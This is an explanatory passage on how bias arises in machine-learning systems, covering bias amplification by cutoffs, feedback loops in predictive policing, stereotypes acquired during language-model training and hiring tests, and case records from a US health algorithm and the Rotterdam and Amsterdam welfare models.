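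Their experiments found long delays in fitting minorities during ordinary training. In the Adult census data, high-income women made up 3 percent of the training records. After the model reached 90 percent accuracy overall, it needed more than four times as much training again to reach 90 percent on these women. In a test on photographs, the researchers cut one of ten categories to 1 percent of its normal size. The smallest network then needed 450 percent extra training, and the largest needed 145 percent. These figures measure accuracy on the training data, so they show how quickly a model fits a minority but not how well it judges new members of it. Longer training would also not improve the 74 percent rule above, because that rule cannot distinguish between the two groups.

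### Cutoffs and bias amplification

In the town with two postcodes, the model trained on the records of employers who favoured As gave qualified Northerners a score of 0.72 and qualified Southerners a score of 0.48. With a cutoff of 0.5, an employer selects all 250 qualified Northerners and nobody from the South, which means 200 of the 500 As and 50 of the 500 Bs. Other ways of using the same scores give very different results.

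| Method | As selected | Bs selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Cutoff of 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| The 300 highest scores, ties broken by lot | 42% | 18% | 0.43 |
| Lottery in which the score is the chance of selection | 33.6% | 26.4% | 0.79 |
| Cutoff of 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Past employers hired Bs at half the rate of As, and the cutoff of 0.5 reduces this to a quarter of the rate. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the training data to 30 in the model's decisions. Bias amplification is the term for this kind of increase.

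The scores alone did not cause this fall in the ratio, because the lottery shows that the gap in the scores is smaller than the gap in the records. The cutoff turns a difference between 0.72 and 0.48 into a difference between selecting everyone and selecting no one. Part of the fall also comes from selecting 250 people when past employers hired 300. With 300 places, the ratio is 0.43, so the gap is still amplified, but much less. A cutoff of 0.4 removes the gap but requires 500 jobs.

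Wang and colleagues measure amplification as the gap in the model's decisions minus the gap in the data, here 30 − 20 = 10 points, and trace it to two kinds of error. A false positive is someone the model selects despite a negative label, and a false negative is someone it passes over despite a positive label. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model selects 40 Northern As whom employers had not hired and passes over 40 Southern As whom they had hired, so the rate for As stays the same. It selects 30 Northern Bs whom employers had not hired and passes over 80 Southern Bs whom they had hired. The model therefore selects 50 fewer of the 500 Bs than employers had hired, which lowers the rate for Bs by 10 points and widens the gap by the same amount.

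This accounting is true of any model. Wang and colleagues also predict the direction of the errors. They expect a marking model to score fluent phrasing as knowledge of science, and therefore to give too many high marks to fluent speakers and too few to English learners. That is plausible, but it depends on the data and does not follow from the accounting.

Amplification is also measured relative to the records. A model with zero amplification would still repeat the 20-point gap in the records, even though half of each group in the town is qualified.

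### Feedback

Decisions can create the records used to make later decisions. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol those places. In a hypothetical case, two districts have equal crime, but past records list 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each week patrols discover ten more crimes, all in the places they patrol.

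If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, they find on average six crimes a week in the first district and four in the second. The expected ratio stays at 60 to 40, so the error doesn't grow, but it isn't corrected either. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, all ten crimes they record each week come from there. The first district's share of the records rises to 80 percent after ten weeks and 96 percent after ninety, and it continues to approach 100 percent.

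Ensign and colleagues analyse the proportional case with an urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour decides which district gets the patrol. If the patrol finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value that averages 60 percent across runs. Starting from 100 balls, about two thirds of runs end between 55 and 65 percent. Starting from six red and four blue, the same proportion end between about 45 and 75 percent, so early chance events matter more when there are few records.

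Unequal crime rates produce a runaway loop even when patrols are assigned proportionally. Suppose every 100 patrols sent to one district find 11 crimes, and every 100 sent to the other find 10. A fair division would send about 52 percent of patrols to the first district. In the urn model, the first district gains slightly more balls per patrol, which bring it more patrols, and in the long run it gets all of them. This can take a very long time, but collecting more data does not prevent it.

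Dividing the number of crimes found in each district by the number of patrols sent there would break the loop, since six crimes found by six patrols and four found by four both give a rate of one crime per patrol. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction of this kind, which gives a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be there. It requires some patrols in every district, because the rate can't be calculated for a district with none.

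Lum and Isaac began the empirical side of the debate by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor that Brantingham co-founded, on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. They then assumed that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

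PredPol replied that it used neither drug offences nor arrests, only crimes that people report. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. Isaac (2018) adds in *Human in the Loop* that a PredPol lobbyist, in emails to the San Francisco police, had listed drug crime among the company's predictions. Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on the estimate of drug use.

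Crime reports from the public limit how far patrols can skew the records. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of reported crimes and police at the scene for about 6 percent. Suppose that 94 of every 100 new records in the two equal districts come from sources other than patrols and are split evenly between the districts. If patrols are assigned in proportion to the records, the records drift back towards 50 to 50. If all patrols go to the district with the longer record, the ratio settles at 53 to 47. The records are then nearly right, but that district still gets every patrol because the rule ignores how small its lead is. Real systems spread patrols more widely by picking many small areas at once, but they also rank places and select only those above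 a cutoff.

Reports from the public can be skewed too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of how often residents of each district were victims and how often they told the police. A PredPol-style model trained only on victims' reports moved predicted hot spots away from high-crime districts where few people report crime and towards districts where more do. This label error arises without a feedback loop. It is hard to guess which way the error will skew by race, and one American study they cite found that victims reported assaults between Black people more often than assaults between any other pairing.

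Another criticism is that patrols may deter crime, so sending police to a place would reduce the crime recorded there later. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this in an American city of over a million people, where PredPol's software picked the 24 riskiest boxes in each district for every shift. In November 2019 the city changed which crimes the software used. The software still computed the boxes it would have picked under the old settings but didn't send them to officers, which gave Jabri a comparison group. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Sending police to a place can therefore reduce its later record of some crimes and add to its record of others. Racial disparities in arrests grew for both serious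 violent crime and traffic incidents. For violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no such racial effect. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers received a map from the algorithm with days when they received one from a human analyst. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the mapped boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but arrests per crime were level or lower because many more crimes occurred there. The trial covered burglary and car crime. Because it compared the algorithm only with the analysts, it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. It also did not examine how patrols changed the data over time.

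In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. They tested PredPol's algorithm in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes. Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight, but the racial gap in patrols relative to crime widened in six. The trend was towards Black neighbourhoods with records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards white ones with records of all crimes. Simpler "hot spots" methods, which send police wherever recorded crime is densest, had similar problems. PredPol's algorithm was generally fairer on average, but its gaps usually grew faster. The simulation left out deterrence and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it omits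 the two effects that the Bogotá and PredPol-box studies found.

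## Training experiments: what happens when the data or the training stage changes

Researchers isolated causes in the patrol simulations by changing one setting and rerunning the software, and they can study training the same way. Suppose Alex's employer adds the records of 500 more staff who live far from work and refits its formula, and Alex's score rises from 58 to 66. If everything else stayed the same, the new records caused the rise. Nobody could learn this by inspecting the finished formula, just as nobody could tell from the town's scores whether employers had favoured group A or the North.

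In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research too often examines finished models and patches their faults instead of asking how training produced those faults. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". Its developer, OpenAI, secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied although the model had not changed, so someone who saw only the pictures might have thought the training data had improved.

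Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so many studies instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saved partway through training. If two checkpoints of one model behave differently, the training between them caused the difference. But that training may include millions of examples and several methods, so the comparison shows when the change happened more precisely than what caused it. Chance can affect the results of both retraining experiments and checkpoint comparisons, so a convincing experiment repeats each condition with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

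### Changing the mix of patients

The cleanest experiments use small models. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. They built seven training sets in which women made up 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 or 100 percent of patients. Each set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and the same balance of patients above and below 60. They repeated every condition with five random seeds and tested all the models on equal numbers of men and women.

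When men made up 75 percent or more of the training set, the standard model was more accurate for men. When women made up 75 or 95 percent, it was about equally accurate for both sexes, and it was more accurate for women only when the training set contained no men. A shortage of women therefore did much more harm than a shortage of men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely on visual cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this. They also ran no significance tests, so the small differences between training sets with similar proportions of men and women deserve little weight.

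The results for age were different. The researchers trained models on mostly younger patients, on an even mix and on mostly older patients, and all three models were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under and least accurate for those over 80. Wrinkles and changes in pigment may hide the signs of cancer in older skin, in which case training on equal numbers would not produce equal accuracy. However, this part of the experiment is flawed because the size of the training set changed along with the age mix. The mostly older set had 2,348 images and the mostly younger set had 4,740. The models might have been more accurate for older patients if the two sets had been equally large.

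Raumanns and colleagues also tried two repairs. One trained the model to predict the patient's sex alongside the diagnosis, in the hope that the extra task would produce more general features. The other penalised the model for using features that revealed sex. Both narrowed the gap in some training sets with many women, but neither did much in sets dominated by men. When 95 percent of the training patients were men, the first model confidently classified nearly all patients as male, including the women. This suggests that the first repair failed there because the model had seen too few women to learn to tell the sexes apart.

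These gaps may not carry over to other systems. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier whose training data also contained more men. That classifier had no significant sex gap, perhaps because its developers used more than 150,000 images. When Raumanns and colleagues tested their models on smartphone photographs from Brazil, accuracy fell and the pattern of gaps changed.

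### When language models acquire stereotypes

A language model's training text has no column for sex or age, so researchers need another way to measure what the model learns about groups. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in a few words. One sentence might describe Italy as full of lazy people, and the other might describe it as full of diligent people. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and the bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 percent means no overall preference. The researchers calculated scores for more than 780 checkpoints on two standard collections of such pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

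Their most detailed record is of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its checkpoints and training data. On CrowS-Pairs, the model scored 46 percent before training, 58 percent at both 40,000 and 130,000 of its 1.9 million pretraining steps, and 60 percent at the end of pretraining. Most of the rise happened in about the first 2 percent of pretraining. An untrained model cannot have learned any stereotypes, so its 46 percent must come from features of the sentences themselves, such as how they divide into word fragments. The rise from that starting point is therefore more informative than the distance from 50 percent.

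The score rose while the model was also rapidly improving at predicting the last word of a passage. Yahia and colleagues propose that one process explains both. A model learns to predict text by learning which words occur together, and stereotypes are among those patterns. To test this, they measured the patterns in the training text with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

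Here P(u) and P(v) are how often each word occurs, and P(u, v) is how often they occur near each other. Suppose a collection has a million passages, with "Italy" in 1,000 and "lazy" in 10,000. If the words were unrelated, about 10 passages would contain both. If 40 do, the pair is four times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is 2. If "diligent" is in 2,000 passages, about two would be expected to contain both "Italy" and "diligent" by chance. If only one does, that pair's PMI is −1. The difference of 3 between the two PMIs means that, relative to chance, "Italy" appears with "lazy" eight times as often as with "diligent".

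The researchers calculated this difference for each sentence pair, then checked whether the model tended to favour the stereotype in the same pairs as the text did, adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. They found no such relationship before training, but a statistically significant one from step 2,000 onward, both in OLMo 2 and in Pythia, a model from another developer. Post-training largely preserved it. This is good evidence that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning ordinary word patterns. It is still a correlation, because nobody retrained the model without the sentences that link Italy to laziness.

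### Changing the text or the seed

Yahia and colleagues came closer to that experiment by comparing 25 models that had the same design and amount of training but were trained on different collections of text. This table gives the bias scores, in percent, for eight of them.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, a mixture of many sources | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
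| Dolma without Flan, a set of instruction examples | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| Falcon and Common Crawl web text | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| The same web text, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| DCLM web text | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM, top 10% by the same filter | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| DCLM, top 3% by a filter for educational text | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Removing Reddit, a large discussion site and an obvious possible source of bias, hardly changed the overall score on either test. The gender scores moved closer to 50 percent on both tests, while the race scores moved in opposite directions. The quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one body of web text and lowered it for another.

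Many of these differences could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent. Each collection of text in the table has only one seed, so a difference of less than about four points is weak evidence that the text mattered. The filter for educational text stands out, with a fall of seven points on CrowS-Pairs. But the fall on StereoSet was only two points, and FineWeb-Edu, a separate collection of educational web text, scored an unremarkable 57.2 percent on CrowS-Pairs. The experiment shows that popular ways of selecting web text do not reliably remove stereotypes. Most of the collections consist largely of English web pages, so the results don't show what would happen with text that contained few stereotypes.

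Choosing the seed with the best score on one benchmark does not solve the problem either. The Pythia model closest to 50 percent on CrowS-Pairs, at 50.1, scored 57.9 on StereoSet. Scores for individual types of stereotype varied much more across the ten seeds than the total scores did. Scores for physical appearance ranged from 46 to 65 percent, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only 14 pairs.

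Post-training barely changed OLMo 2 1B's total score on CrowS-Pairs, which was 59.8 percent before and 59.7 percent after. But the score rose from 53 to 58 percent for nationality and from 62 to 66 percent for gender, and fell from 60 to 56 percent for race.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal workings of three small models before and after post-training. They added random noise to the words that name a group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype. Then they replaced the model's internal values at one position with those from a run without noise and measured how much of the preference returned. Values from the version before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own values did, and the same was true in reverse. This suggests that post-training had not rebuilt these associations. Across nine comparisons, the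 strength of the preferences changed by between −9 and +14 percent. Only three changes were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases.

The researchers conclude that effective repairs must happen during pretraining. That is reasonable for sentence probabilities, but it is less clear whether it also holds for decisions about applicants, because a recruiter who uses a language model asks it to choose between people, not to compare the probabilities of two sentences.

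### Hiring choices before and after post-training

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested such choices in ten open models from different developers, using a base version of each, which has had only pretraining, and a post-trained version. They gave the models a vacancy and two short applicant profiles assembled from real American job data, and asked whom to interview. They gave one applicant eight identities, using names that signal race and sex and graduation years that imply an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They repeated each comparison 20 times, with the applicants in either order, for a total of 121,600 choices per model version.

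Post-training made the models' choices depend more on qualifications. How well an applicant's skills, degree and job title matched the vacancy explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 percent in the post-trained models'. Race, sex and age together explained 1.5 percent before post-training and 1.6 percent after.

Post-training nevertheless increased the effect of age. Base models picked the older version of an applicant about 2 percentage points less often than the younger version, and post-training widened that gap by another 3.6 points. Choices shifted against older applicants in eight of the ten models and slightly towards them in the other two. The largest shift was in IBM's Granite 4, from no gap to 10 points. Post-training also shifted choices towards Black applicants by an average of 1.5 points and towards women by an average of 1.1 points, but these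 averages depend heavily on a few models. The average shift on race is close to zero without Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3, whose base versions had disfavoured Black applicants by about 7 points.

The meaning of the age gap is somewhat unclear because the profiles list one job title and no length of service. The graduation year is therefore also the only clue to how long someone has worked, and a model might treat the same title as a sign of slower progress at 55 than at 30. The older applicant loses out whether the model is responding to age itself or to apparent slow progress, but the remedy could differ, since a fuller résumé might fix the latter.

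Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. This would happen to about 1 percent of applicants if each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, and to about 50 percent if the ten models were identical. The actual share was 5.6 percent for base models and 17.3 percent for post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, the share averaged 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

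Most of the increase came from growing agreement about qualifications, while agreement about demographic traits grew much less. Someone had to lose each comparison, and ten good recruiters would also agree if one applicant were plainly better. The 17.3 percent therefore doesn't estimate how many people would be shut out of work, especially since real applicants face different rivals at each employer. The figure also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10 for one applicant at a time, exclusion rose from under 1 percent to about half. Ratings again shifted against older applicants, but by only 0.075 of a point.

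For one model family, OLMo 3, the researchers could test each stage of post-training separately. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of requests with good answers. It widened the age gap from 5 to 10 points and produced the largest gain in the use of qualifications. The next stage adjusts the model with pairs of better and worse answers, and the last rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Neither of these later stages changed the age gap much. The fine-tuning examples are therefore the most likely source of the shift in OLMo 3, but this is little evidence about the other nine families.

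### Who appears in generated stories

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak studied the same stages in a smaller OLMo 3 model. They had it write stories about a person with a given occupation and level of education, then used another model to classify each character's sex. They generated 9,600 stories, covering 15 occupations and several settings for randomness.

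The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the second stage and 3.14 times after the last. If half of the base model's characters in some occupation were women, a factor of 3.14 would raise their share to about 76 percent. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of the American workforce. The order of the occupations remained stereotypical, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely.

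Word counts in the fine-tuning data do not explain the shift. Words for women were only 7.7 percent more common than words for men, and mentions of the 15 occupations referred mostly to men. A model that copied those proportions would have moved only slightly towards women, or away from them. If post-training caused the shift, something else about the examples, or about how the model generalises from them, must be responsible.

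Gadhia and colleagues' comparison of the base model with the later versions changes the prompt as well as the training. The base model cannot follow instructions, so they gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, while they asked the later versions to write a story. The three later versions received the same prompt, but their results are uncertain enough that the apparent increase after supervised fine-tuning could be noise.

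For another 9,600 stories, the researchers specified the character's sex. Post-training clearly increased the variety of content in the stories about men, but increased it much less or not at all in those about women. A model can therefore write about women more often without writing more varied stories about them.

### Why the studies disagree about post-training

Post-training hardly changed the overall preference for stereotyped sentences, but it more than doubled the average age gap in hiring choices and roughly tripled the odds that a character was female. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things.

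Suppose a base model writes stories in which 10 percent of engineers and 90 percent of nurses are women, and post-training triples the odds that a character in either job is a woman. The shares rise to 25 and 96 percent, so a count of the women in the stories would show a large change. But the odds that a nurse is a woman are 81 times the odds for an engineer both before and after post-training, so a test of how strongly the model links women with nursing rather than engineering would show no change.

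Related models also show one measure of bias shifting while another barely changes. In the larger OLMo 3 model that Bone and colleagues tested, the advantage for women in hiring was 2.6 points before post-training and 2.4 after, although the smaller model's stories shifted strongly towards women. On age, OLMo 2 1B's stereotype score was 60.4 percent both before and after post-training, while the age gap in the larger OLMo 3 model's hiring choices nearly doubled. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in size and generation, but they give employers little reason to treat a good score on sentence pairs as evidence of fair hiring.

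Base models may also look fairer in hiring tests because they are bad at the task. The base version of Granite 4 had no age gap, but its choices had almost no relation to the applicants' skills. A model that picks nearly at random cannot discriminate much, and learning to use a profile may include learning to use the graduation year. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, already relied heavily on skills, and its age gap still grew from 6 to 13 points after post-training. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 also made good use of skills before post-training, and its gap shrank from 3 points to 1.

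Pretraining therefore seems to supply the associations, while post-training can change how they affect a decision. That fits the reversal of racial gaps between generations of commercial models. It also means that a developer must choose which outcome to measure before choosing a repair. If a post-trained model ranks Alex, who is over 60, below Robin, the fine-tuning examples are a sensible place to look for the cause. But neither Bone and colleagues nor Gadhia and colleagues removed some of those examples and retrained the model, so we don't know which examples, if any, would need to be removed.

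## Case records: deployed systems in health, welfare and lending

Training experiments can isolate a cause, but they do not show how much difference it makes once an organisation relies on a model. Measuring that requires a working system's inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the people it scored. Organisations seldom release all of these. Researchers and journalists have obtained many of them for a few systems, and the causes they found range from a badly chosen label to the direct use of sex and age.

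### Health: cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

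Although race was not among the inputs, Black patients at the cutoff for automatic enrolment had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The tool's label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Hospitals and insurers spent less on surgery and specialists for them, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors'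 prejudice, but they cannot separate the effects of these with their data. Whatever the reasons, a correct prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. A check against the label would have found almost nothing wrong, just as a check against the firm's files found no error in the model that predicted employees' recorded mistakes.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

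| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused much of the gap. The patients picked out by the illness model accounted for less of the hospital's total spending than those picked out by the cost model. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the two groups accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

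The same study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This comes from a separate simulation, which replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The simulation used each patient's race and actual illness, and it never added sicker white patients from below the cutoff. The result therefore measures the size of the problem but is a poor forecast of what a better label would achieve.

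The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on stored data, and the company and the researchers still had to turn the new label into a product.

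Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have offset the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. In simulations that selected among patients with similar scores, their share was 18.3 percent when patients were chosen at random and 26.9 percent when those with the worst predicted health were chosen. The doctors therefore offset only a small part of the bias. The simulations leave out practical obstacles to enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the doctors may not have been responsible for all of the shortfall.

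Developers cannot always change the label, and their choice of inputs matters too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how that choice affects which patients a tool identifies in the same health programmes. More inputs usually improve a prediction of the label, but some may do so for the wrong reason. The distance to the nearest specialist, for example, might help predict a patient's bills because it measures access to care. Leaving it out could make a model worse at predicting cost but better at finding sick people.

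### Welfare: what Rotterdam's model used

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Investigators could ask for bank statements or visit homes, and small errors sometimes led to reduced benefits or large repayment demands.

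Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and its code and published an analysis in 2023. It also obtained the training records, with names and postcodes removed, because the city had accidentally left them in a file of charts. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' assessments, some of them about physical appearance.

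The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the records, such as women and men. They then made copies of the records that differed in one trait, such as one listing everyone as a woman and another listing everyone as a man, and ran both through the model. Since all other inputs stayed the same, any difference in scores between the copies came from the model's use of that trait.

When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. When they recorded everyone as a woman, it flagged about 1.25 times as many as when they recorded everyone as a man. Age had the largest effect, and younger people scored higher.

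Family status shows why both comparisons are useful. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the records overall. But when the journalists changed every record to describe a parent of one child, that group was over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other inputs correlated with having children, such as the length of a past relationship. Removing the number of children from the model would have left most of the gap.

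The pattern was reversed for sex. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone produced a gap of almost 0.02. Women's other characteristics partly offset the penalty, so an audit that compared only average scores would have underestimated it.

The model took sex and age as inputs, so it needed no proxies for them. Language is a proxy for ethnic origin, at least in Tschantz's sense of capacity. Across the Netherlands, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal welfare, and the country's human rights institute regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. The experiment also establishes proxy use, because changing the language inputs changed the score, but it does not establish why language helped predict the label. The label counted honest mistakes as well as fraud, and people with poor Dutch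 may make more mistakes on Dutch forms. If so, the model would have been using language to predict mistakes on forms, although migrants would still have borne most of the extra investigations.

Lighthouse Reports could show who received high scores, but not whether the model was wrong more often about migrants, women or parents. It might have been able to check this with each person's outcome, but Rotterdam withheld that data.

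The training records were also unrepresentative. The city drew them from random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the records had broken a rule, compared with around 21 percent in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set of that size would have included about 880. The model relied more on age than on any other factor, but it had very few young people to learn from. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent better than picking people at random.

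The journalists also combined traits into profiles. The model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. The contrast is extreme because they built the profiles from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score.

Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city said it had not used the test. Other internal checks found bias. The city changed the inputs four times but did not remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021. It later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write Dutch poorly.

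### Welfare: Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. That year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and most of them were migrants or migrants' children. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate.

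The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took. The city limited the model to 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect, and consulted data-protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte. It went ahead even though an advisory council that included welfare recipients objected to the whole project, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

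The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city mainly measured fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports put this share at 17.7 percent for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent for Dutch applicants. The rate for people with a non-Western nationality was nearly twice that for people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. These gaps appeared even though the city had left the protected traits out of the model.

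By another measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. Among the people the model flagged, 39.6 percent of the Dutch applicants had done nothing that needed investigation, compared with 33.3 percent of the others. The city gave priority to the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers' errors ran in the opposite direction to the model's, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often, so the model had not simply copied their current habits.

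To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. Multiplying the 60 by 0.83 and the 40 by 1.25 makes each group count as about 50. Swapping the weights for the remaining 40 non-Western and 60 Western applicants makes those groups count as about 50 each too. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so inputs that reveal it are less useful to the model. Amsterdam adjusted its data in this direction, and the gap in false alarms between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the new model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the city listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the planned pilot.

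In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the project in November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

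The training data partly explains this failure. More than half of the cases in it needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. A model trained on such data tends to give scores that are too high. A higher cutoff would have reduced false alarms but not necessarily closed the gaps between groups.

Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22 percent gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. An unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from earlier ones, in which case weights that suited the earlier applications would not suit the new ones.

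Reweighting had side effects even before the pilot. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and the correction for nationality widened that gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents. These findings depend on totals that the city calculated for the journalists, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

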